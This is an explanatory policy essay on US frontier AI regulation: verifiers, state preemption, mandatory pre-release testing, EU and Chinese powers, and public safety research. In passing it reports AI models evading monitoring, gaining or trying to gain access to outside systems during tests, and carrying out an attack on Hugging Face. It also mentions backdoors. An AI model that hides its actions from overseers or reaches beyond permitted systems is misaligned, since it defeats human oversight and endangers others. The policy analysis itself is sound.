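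When Calder releases a model, it publishes its risk assessments and their results, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and national security. Knowingly false statements are illegal. About every three months, Calder also sends the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, so the government may learn of a dangerous capability before customers can use it.

Suppose Calder's engineers then discover that a model has been disguising its actions to avoid the company's monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this. If the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, Calder must report it within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred.

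Calder also faces two outside checks. The annual auditor checks whether Calder followed its own framework, while the licensed verifier assesses whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The verifier judges this by whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It reports at least every six months and is entitled to unredacted records and access to staff.

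That standard may permit very large risks. Suppose Calder expects its model to bring $60 billion in benefits, and the verifier estimates a 1 per cent chance that it will cause $4 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $40 billion, less than the expected benefits, so on a simple reading the model passes. The bill does not specify whose benefits count or how to compare money with lives.

If the verifier recommends, for example, a stronger filter against requests for help with cyberattacks, it sends its report to Calder and the Under Secretary at the same time. Calder has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate. Within 30 days of the report, Calder must send the government a summary that includes this opinion and publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report.

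A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. A final order requires a full written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations can lead to prison.

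Ordinary violations cost up to $1 million a day. If Calder refused for a whole year to hire a verifier, it could owe $365 million, about 12 per cent of its average annual revenue. That is a much stronger deterrent than the state fines.

### The dispute over state laws

For three years, the June draft would have preempted (overridden) state regulation of how companies develop AI models, but not of how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The main federal duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

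Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze in June. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court against state protections. One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill on safety plans had failed after the White House opposed it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", he said at a Washington panel on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia was criticising the frontier bill, but the July text has no three-year limit, so its restriction on the states would last until Congress changed it.

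That restriction is narrower. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, protections for minors and rules for their own purchasing. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and S.B. 315 as the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not appear to spare existing laws.

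The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the savings estimate depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

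The patchwork argument is weaker for safety frameworks than for AI law in general. Only three states have enacted laws that require such frameworks, and the laws are similar in structure. At the December panel, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, used age-verification laws as his example of conflicting state rules. New York's deadline is shorter than California's, but this is a small inconvenience for a frontier model developer, which can meet the shorter deadline everywhere. The argument would be stronger if more states passed laws with requirements that a company could not meet at the same time.

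Trahan began to rewrite the bill in November. According to her summary of 19 November, the new version would replace the restriction with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

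A federal floor still requires someone to decide which law protects people more. California's 15-day reporting deadline is clearly weaker than the federal bill's 72-hour one. Fines are harder to compare. New York can seek $3 million for a repeated violation, while the federal maximum is $1 million for each day a violation continues, so the federal penalty is higher only for violations that last more than three days. Courts would also have to decide whether to compare single provisions or whole laws.

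The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. That majority improves the prospects of the November version, but neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

### The weak plan that satisfies the law

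A developer can obey a law on safety frameworks by publishing an unambitious one. Imagine that a developer, Calder, promises to "conduct appropriate testing" for biological risks and to "consider" safeguards if the results are worrying. An auditor who checks only whether companies kept their promises will almost certainly pass Calder, but will fail a more careful competitor that promised four specific tests and completed three. A law enforced this way gives companies a reason to promise less.

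In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a plan to prevent this, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The plan accepts that developers have the deepest expertise and should help shape safety standards, but it gives the government the final decision. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for every framework and update them regularly. The plan would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

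Each framework would have to address weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each area, the developer would explain how it tests, why those tests are sufficient, which results would require it to act, and when it would notify the government. Calder's promise to "conduct appropriate testing" would not meet these requirements. The regulator could change a technical requirement as the science improved, but could not lower the level of safety.

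ARI also distinguishes between whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough, two questions that can be confused in an audit. Private verifiers could eventually help answer the first question, but the government would always answer the second. Federal examiners would do all the checking at first. Later, if there were a healthy market for verifiers, one accredited verifier would work alongside them in each risk area. In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, while federal examiners continued to do some of the checking.

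The FRONTIER Act already contains part of this answer, since its Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for frameworks. However, the bill does not specify how demanding these must be, and only the very large developers would have a verifier judging adequacy. A developer that spends $2 billion in three years might build a dangerous model and undergo only the compliance audit. ARI's plan applies all its checks to every covered developer.

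ARI's answer creates a problem for the original argument. If companies should write the rules because regulators know too little, regulators may also know too little to judge whether the rules are adequate. ARI replies that the regulator can learn from the developers' own practice and, when one company demonstrates a stronger safeguard, require it of everyone in the next cycle. This could reward a careful developer, because competitors would have to match its spending, but it could also discourage developers from trying expensive safeguards that might become compulsory. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the leading companies see safety as an advantage over competitors or mainly as an expense.

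### Verifiers whom the developer pays

A company that chooses and pays its own verifier can replace one it finds too strict, and the verifier knows this. Field experiments with auditors in other industries suggest that who pays auditors can change what they report. Utah legislators are considering how to prevent such conflicts of interest.

The FRONTIER Act bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's results. A licensed verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the findings privately before the government sees them. The verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, but it can defend itself by showing that it identified the problem and recommended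 an adequate remedy. This gives it a strong reason to put criticism in writing.

These rules do not change who selects the verifier. ARI would send all fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of a verifier's income from any one developer, and require regular rotation. These measures are stronger, but the cap is difficult to apply in a small market. If no client may provide more than 20 per cent of a verifier's income, the verifier needs at least five clients. If only six developers needed verification, only one verifier could meet the cap without finding other work. ARI recognises this and would adjust the cap to the size of the market.

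The threat of lawsuits could also make verifiers careful, but the FRONTIER Act largely removes it. After a catastrophe, people can sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Supporters can argue that no firm would otherwise accept the work, because one lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster could destroy it. ARI would allow limited protection while government examiners are mainly responsible, but not once private examinations become the main safeguard. That seems better, since the protection is hardest to justify when nobody else is checking.

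### Too few qualified verifiers

ARI states that no healthy market for independent verification exists today. Verifiers need people who understand frontier models well enough to notice what a developer has missed, but developers and government testers recruit from the same small group. Requiring independence shrinks the pool further, because many of the best candidates have recently worked for the companies they would examine.

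Supporters can partly answer this by pointing to the FRONTIER Act. Guaranteed customers would encourage firms to hire and train staff before the work begins, and verifiers could subcontract specialised tasks while remaining responsible for the result. Very large developers would have at least a year to comply after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier with spare capacity. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report annually on the market and its independence.

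Because the deadline depends on the first licence, the duty to hire a verifier would never begin if no suitable firm applied or the Under Secretary issued no licences. ARI's plan would start with government examiners, so it would work even if no private market appeared. But Congress would have to fund those examiners, and the government would have to hire them at competitive salaries.

Schruers raised a more basic problem at the December panel, arguing that lawmakers must define what an audit measures before anyone can audit an AI company. He suggested drawing on standards organisations such as ISO. Verification therefore still requires agreed technical standards, because without them verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

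### Advice that the developer may reject

The FRONTIER Act mostly imposes duties to report and respond. Suppose the verifier tells Calder that its cyber filter is inadequate, and Calder answers within 14 days that it will leave the filter unchanged. The verifier records its disagreement, and Calder includes it in its report to the Under Secretary. Calder has met the deadline and the reporting duty. The bill before the U.S. House penalises a very large developer for failing to hire a verifier, grant access or submit the required reports, but does not list rejecting a recommendation as a violation.

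The Secretary of Commerce could intervene only if the danger were imminent, so a serious but slower risk could remain on record for months while Calder continued to sell the model. The Under Secretary must write rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", and might close this gap by using them to make some remedies compulsory. But the phrase appears among the rules for licensing verifiers, so Calder could argue that it does not apply to developers.

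Supporters have good reasons not to make every recommendation binding. If they were all binding, a private firm could dictate changes to a product without answering to voters, and it might recommend excessive precautions to protect its own licence. ARI also reserves binding decisions for the government. Even advisory recommendations would have some force, because the public version of the report would show that the verifier had found a weakness, though perhaps not its details. The bill also gives developers no immunity of their own, so if criminals later exploited the weak filter, injured people could use the verifier's warning as evidence that Calder knew about it. A simple amendment could keep the verifier's role advisory but let the Under Secretary order a developer to adopt a recommendation, after hearing its objections, without waiting for an imminent catastrophe.

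## The case for mandatory government testing before release

Under the FRONTIER Act, Calder could start selling a model before its verifier had reported on it. Supporters of mandatory government testing want a state agency to examine the most capable models before customers get them. They disagree about whether the agency should also be able to stop a release.

### Why before release, and why the state

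A developer cannot recall an AI model the way a car maker recalls cars with faulty brakes. It can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back what users have already got from it, such as a working attack on the control software of a power grid. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so it cannot withdraw the model at all. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, chief executive Dario Amodei reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Defenders need time to repair such weaknesses before attackers have the same tool, and testing after release cannot give them that time.

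The main argument for government testing is that governments hold secret information that private testers lack. To judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps have defeated past weapons programmes, and much of that knowledge is classified. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the things no private company can replicate. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

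This advantage is not yet fully realized. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's proposal clause by clause. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that the agencies holding the secrets have no usable arrangements for passing them to model testers, and that getting the information to the right people may be harder than gathering it.

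A legal duty to test also covers developers that would otherwise refuse. Anthropic worked with the government after it announced Mythos, but Rep. Josh Gottheimer warned in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* that such voluntary cooperation will not always be the norm. The duty also keeps careful developers from falling behind rivals that skip the test.

Supporters can also point to the small number of companies involved. Governments usually license private assessors when there are too many products for officials to examine, but Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for the government to assess directly. This would avoid relying on verifiers who depend on fees from the companies they judge, though the government would be hiring from the same small pool of experts.

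### From licences to the comparison with drugs

Markus Anderljung and many colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies set out much of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after a developer has tested a model, that developers struggle to make a released model reliably safe against misuse, and that these abilities spread because others can copy, steal or reproduce a model. They concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and enforcement that could extend to licences for releasing frontier models.

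A U.S. Senate bill in the previous session of Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced another Senate bill in September 2025. Neither became law, and the Trump administration opposed binding rules.

Mythos briefly changed the administration's position. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared a process then under discussion to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs, according to the newsletter article *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026). Under that process, advanced models would be released to the public only after safety testing. The executive order President Trump signed a few weeks later kept the review voluntary.

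An American company cannot sell a new medicine until it has shown the FDA that the medicine is safe and effective for a stated use. The company has to produce the evidence, and it cannot start selling just because the agency is slow to decide. Supporters of mandatory AI testing want to shift the burden of proof in a similar way, so that a developer has to show that its model is safe enough before release, rather than others having to prove that it is dangerous.

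Other parts of drug approval transfer badly. A clinical trial measures what a drug does to patients with a particular illness, but a general-purpose model has many uses, and testers can only search for the dangers they have thought of. A drug's molecule also stays the same for decades, while a developer may revise a model several times a year. Daniel Ho of Stanford University has warned that testing before release is important but insufficient, and wants the government to also collect reports of harm afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Drug regulators already collect such reports, so his point is mainly a reason to copy more of drug regulation.

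Under a 1938 American statute, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180. In 1962, Congress replaced this rule with a much stricter one that required the FDA to approve a drug before sale. Some current AI proposals resemble the 1938 rule more than the modern one.

### Four American proposals

| Proposal | Which models | Who tests | Time limit | Power to block | If the government is late |
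|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | None | Only against a developer that refuses to take part or hand over materials | The bill has no rule, since it sets no deadline |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer also has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | The developer and an independent evaluator; perhaps a government agency later | No government review period before release | Several options, including a ban on releasing further models | The question does not arise |
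| OpenAI's proposal, September 2026 | The most capable models, with thresholds based on capability | The US centre for AI standards and testing | A fixed period of unstated length | None | The developer may release without penalty |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | "Covered foundation models", when new or substantially modified | National Security Agency (NSA) | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release |

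The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), known as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would require developers to give the Department of Energy a model's code, weights and training data on request. Developers that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day, but the department could not block a model's release because of poor test results. Chemical Facility Security News, in its *Review* (2025), nonetheless calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of its information duties and fines, and expects it to grow into active regulation. The bill provides no new money for the department's work.

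The results would mainly inform the next law. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would recommend a permanent system of oversight, which might include licences. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would also prepare options that could include nationalisation. The data might be hard to interpret, because the U.S. bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this would include a chatbot writing 300 words when asked for 200.

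The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June is looser in detail than its reputation as a stricter scheme suggests. Khan compares it to aviation safety rules, under which the government can block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. Amodei compared AI with cars, aviation and medicines when he presented it, as Quartz reports. Under the framework, the developer tests its own models, and an independent evaluator reviews its risk reports and publishes an opinion. An agency could then act if the paperwork was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic presents the agency's powers as a set of options and would let legislators start with a light one. The ban it describes applies to further models until the developer corrects the violation, and the agency could restrict a model already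 on sale only "in extreme cases".

In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. For the details, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) relies on the blueprint the company had published in June. Under the blueprint, developers would have to submit models once the US centre had enough expertise and capacity. The centre would recommend safeguards, and the developer would make the decision, publish the findings and explain its response.

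Even if a test cannot stop a release, it may still change it, because a published government warning, like a verifier's, could embarrass the developer and count against it in court. OpenAI also argues against giving a single institution control over release. Khan accepts that this has value, and that disclosure and liability can work for most risks, but not for catastrophes, which no later lawsuit can undo. She objects most to the deadline, because a model is released untested if the centre is too busy or short of staff to test it in time. She would prefer to give an overworked tester a limited extension.

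### A model under the American AI Security Act

Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it with Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends. Suppose it has become law, and Calder has finished a model that the Commerce Department's regulations cover.

On 1 March, day 0, Calder gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, Calder's own safety tests and the release plans. The NSA looks for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. At UK AISI's pace, automated tests would take until about day 14. Suppose the results show unusual skill at finding flaws in the software that runs water treatment plants. Specialists spend the next two weeks trying to get past Calder's filters to see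 whether an ordinary customer could use that skill.

If the NSA had finished by 31 March, day 30, with no recommendations, Calder could have released the model. But the bill allows one extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, and the agency takes it. On day 45 it recommends a stronger filter and limits on who can use the most capable version. Calder makes the changes in ten days and releases the model on 25 April, day 55. If Calder had disagreed with the recommendations, it could not have explained its reasons and released the model anyway, as it could under OpenAI's plan.

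If instead the specialists are still working on 30 April, day 60, and the NSA has sent no recommendation, the bill permits Calder to release the model. According to MeriTalk, the exception depends on whether the government has finished, so suspicious but incomplete results would apparently not prevent the release.

How often models went on sale without a completed review would depend on staffing. If a full review took one team 40 days and three developers submitted models on the same day, a single team reviewing them in turn would finish on days 40, 80 and 120, so two of the three models could go on sale before their reviews were complete. Three teams would finish all the reviews by day 40. The same statute could therefore prevent the release of unreviewed models or only delay it briefly, depending on the NSA's budget.

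The starting point of the 60-day clock would also matter. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market partly by ruling its maker's application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The Commerce Department could give the NSA a similar protection by starting the clock only when a developer has handed over all the required material. Otherwise, Calder could use up part of the 60 days by answering questions slowly.

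### Powers that already exist in Europe and China

The European Commission has had compulsory powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Jordamøn notes that this year's delay to the high-risk rules did not affect these powers. The Commission can demand documents from a provider. If those do not settle whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must grant access, which can include source code. The Commission can then require safeguards, restrict the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

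Fines run up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Calder's turnover was $3 billion last year, it could be fined up to $90 million for refusing access or ignoring an order. A year of violations under the FRONTIER Act could cost it $365 million, but an order to withdraw from the European market could cost it more than either penalty.

Under these powers, a provider can still release a model without waiting for the Commission to test it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets, or will meet, the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so officials may hear about it long before the public does. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's capacity is also limited. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before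 it adjourns* puts the enforcement team at 36 people.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, go further. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The company or an outside assessor examines the training data and the model's answers. The results then go to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can run its own tests before passing the file to Beijing. The regulator had listed 346 such services by the end of March 2025. Companies that build on a model already on the list go through a simpler local registration.

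The security requirements that accompany the assessment, which became a national standard in November 2025, call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. To pass, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 or more questions. Most of the risks on the list concern content, such as material that threatens state power, discriminates, or infringes someone's rights, so a service could pass comfortably and still be able to help with a cyberattack.

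China has examined hundreds of services before release, which weakens the claim that prior review is unworkable. But its tests are much easier to run than tests for dangerous abilities, and much of their purpose is to protect the government's control over speech. A critic of state testing could reasonably fear that another government would use mandatory tests for censorship too.

### Thresholds that age

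A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, because a developer knows how much computation it used. But better methods let developers build equally capable models with less. Suppose a dangerous model needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today, and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. After one year, an equally dangerous model needs about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. After three years, it needs about 7 × 10²⁴, which is also below Anthropic's threshold.

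The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lets the Energy Secretary propose a new definition of which models it covers, but Congress has to enact a joint resolution before the definition takes effect. That guards against an agency expanding its own powers, but makes corrections slow. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year and might eventually replace them with measures of capability. OpenAI wants rules based on capability from the start. Such rules are circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. A sensible compromise is to use computing power or spending to decide who must run a short screening test, and the result to decide who faces a full government review.

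### Delay and the advantage of large companies

If Calder released four substantially modified models a year and the NSA reviewed each for 30 days, Calder would have a model under review for 120 days of the year, or 240 days if every review took the full 60. Defenders would also have to wait for these models. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argues that trusted defenders need the newest models quickly to stay ahead of attackers.

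The delay to customers could be shorter than these figures suggest, because the NSA can run its tests while Calder runs its own final ones. The government can also allow early use by selected defenders, as Anthropic did in April when it limited Mythos to a small group of organisations. A statute might also save developers time. In July Lehane complained that the government was already testing models before settling the standards and timetable, and asked for a consistent process.

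The Next Web instead objects that OpenAI's list of requirements matches what a rich laboratory already does. A large company would meet them easily, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. Khan likewise expects testing and audits to burden start-ups entering the frontier. Lehane would limit the rules to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, but that protects small companies only while they stay small, so the law should also specify who pays for the test. If the government pays, the remaining burden is mostly delay.

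### A veto in political hands

A government that can veto the release of AI models can also use that power against companies it dislikes. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its safeguards for military use. Quartz reports that the dispute concerned domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If officials could also have held back the company's next model, they would have had more leverage.

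Three months later, Anthropic proposed a power to block releases, with limits. The agency might have to go to court instead of acting alone. It could act only on the listed violations, could not substitute its own estimate of the risk, and would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. In an emergency it could impose a temporary remedy, which would end if a court did not uphold it. These limits seem well worth having, though they would work less well in an NSA review, where a company might be unable to see the classified evidence behind a recommendation.

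### Models whose weights anyone can download

Open-weight models give the strongest reason for testing before release and also show its limits. Once a model is published, the developer cannot see how people use it, so incident reporting, as Khan notes, largely fails to cover it. Users can also remove the safeguards, so testers should examine an open model without its filters. They might reasonably approve a version that runs on the developer's servers but object to publishing its weights. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts open-source release as deployment, so its ban would cover these models.

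A foreign developer can publish weights on servers that American law does not easily reach. A companion bill from Gottheimer would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, but criminals could still download them. Lehane expects open models to keep approaching today's frontier, and warns against turning frontier safety rules into a policy against open weights. He argues that most open models compete on cost and control, and that rules triggered by capability would not apply to them.

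Supporters' better reply is that testing gives people time to prepare. If open models trail the best closed ones by a year, a test that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model today gives hospitals and power companies about a year's warning before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. The warning helps only if somebody acts on it, so Anthropic pairs its testing rules with public investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks.

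### Danger before release

A review before public release could not have prevented July's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained or tried to gain access to outside systems during tests, according to The Next Web. A company may use its most capable model for months before selling it, including to write code and do research. Most of the proposals impose their strictest duty when the model is sold.

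The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines deployment as access outside the developer's custody, so its ban would not cover internal use. But developers would have to cooperate once they take steps to begin a training run, and the Department of Energy could use that duty to request the weights of an unreleased model. Anthropic's risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones it sells. OpenAI concedes that tests triggered by deployment may not give governments enough information, and would also have certified assessors periodically check internal use.

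Some legislators want emergency powers instead of testing before release. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Such an order helps only after someone has noticed the problem.

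Supporters of testing could call for an earlier test, at the point where a developer gives a model wide internal access and the tools to act by itself. OpenAI has adopted roughly this kind of gate for its model Astra, which must pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, before broader use inside the company. Lehane describes this as the company's own practice and does not ask Congress to require it. A legal requirement would put government testers much further inside the companies, where they would examine models that developers were still changing. A test just before release comes early enough to address misuse by outsiders but too late for a model that might act against its own developer, so a law that relied on that test alone would miss the kind of incident that has already happened.

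## The case for government-run and publicly funded safety research

Technical standards, outside verification and mandatory testing all depend on knowledge that is still incomplete, such as how to tell whether an AI agent is hiding its actions. Supporters of public safety research want governments to build that knowledge by employing researchers, funding others in universities and non-profits, and perhaps running a laboratory jointly with other countries.

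### Why companies do too little

The economist Richard Nelson set out the basic argument in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). A company that pays for basic research bears the whole cost, but its competitors can use many of the results for free, so companies do less of it than would be best for society.

Backdoors are harmful behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model during training. Suppose a reliable way to find them would cost $50 million to develop and save each of six developers $20 million. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $30 million, although the six together would gain $70 million. They could share the cost, but each would do better if the other five paid. Hospitals and other users would also save money, but those savings would not go to the developers.

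The case for public research is stronger for some kinds of safety work than for others. Developers have good commercial reasons to study how to make a model follow instructions, because customers notice when it does not. They have less reason to study dangers that fall mainly on outsiders, or to publish results that make their own products look bad. Some still do a good deal of this work. For example, Anthropic and UK AISI ran a large study of backdoors together.

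In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. That fraction is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it depends heavily on what counts as safety.

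### What a regulator needs to know

Suppose Calder reports that its new model scored poorly on a test of biological knowledge. The model may be harmless, or Calder's staff may have given it poor instructions, too few attempts or no software tools. An official who has only read such reports will tend to accept the harmless explanation. A tester who has run similar tests on competitors' models is more likely to notice if Calder's set-up was weak. UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, according to its director (Beaumont 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). Few developers are likely to have such a broad basis for comparison, because they mostly test their own models.

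Writing standards also requires this knowledge. A committee needs no new science to describe how a company should handle complaints, but it cannot set a pass mark for a dangerous ability until testers agree on what a score means. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test the safety of AI agents, even for a task as simple as booking a flight.

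Public researchers can also prepare the rest of government for a crisis. UK AISI has run exercises with national security officials to help them coordinate faster in one. Developers have little reason to organise such exercises.

### Institutes inside government

UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. By March 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). Transformer puts its total staff at more than three times that of the US centre.

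These institutes study models they do not own, so their work starts with an access agreement. Typically, a developer lets the institute's staff test a model before release, sometimes with its filters switched off. The staff report the weaknesses they find, and the developer decides which to fix.

The British government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere that include commitments to work with UK AISI. A partnership with Google DeepMind, agreed in late 2025, goes further on research, covering shared data, joint publications and work on chain-of-thought monitoring (checking the reasoning a model writes down before it answers). The US centre's agreements provide for joint research and voluntary tests of what NIST calls "priority national security capabilities".

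The US centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

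### Grants to outside researchers

A government can also pay researchers who would not join the civil service. The funder publishes a list of problems, researchers submit proposals, reviewers choose among them, and the funded researchers usually publish their results.

UK AISI's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen its first 60 projects in eight countries.

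The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. To apply its approach to a power grid, engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise rule, such as a limit on how much power each line may carry. An AI system then proposes how to route the electricity, together with a proof that the plan obeys the rule, and a simpler program checks the proof before the plan is used. The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the grid, so the approach suits machinery better than open-ended conversation.

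The US National Science Foundation started a $20 million programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in 2023 with money from the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute commissions part of its research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

Grants reach more people and ideas than a single institute can, but recipients seldom get access to a developer's unreleased models. They also need computing power. The United States has run the National AI Research Resource as a pilot since 2024 to give academics computing power, data and tools. The House science committee voted 29 to 0 in June 2026 for a bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, worried that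 advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

### Proposals for a shared laboratory

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, opened in 1954 because no European country could afford to compete alone with the United States and the Soviet Union. A treaty requires its members to fund it jointly. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want something similar, but they disagree about what it would do. The organisers of a debate at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy listed training frontier models, building socially useful applications and doing basic safety research as possible purposes.

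Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described an international body in which the best researchers would take the final steps towards human-level AI together (quoted in the blog New Savanna, 2026). The European proposals are mostly about competitiveness. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised to pool resources in a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN. *CERN for AI*, a proposal from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that the investment is too large for any one European government or company. The computer scientists Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens call for a single research centre to restore Europe's technological sovereignty, in a viewpoint summarised by the European university association CESAER (*Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

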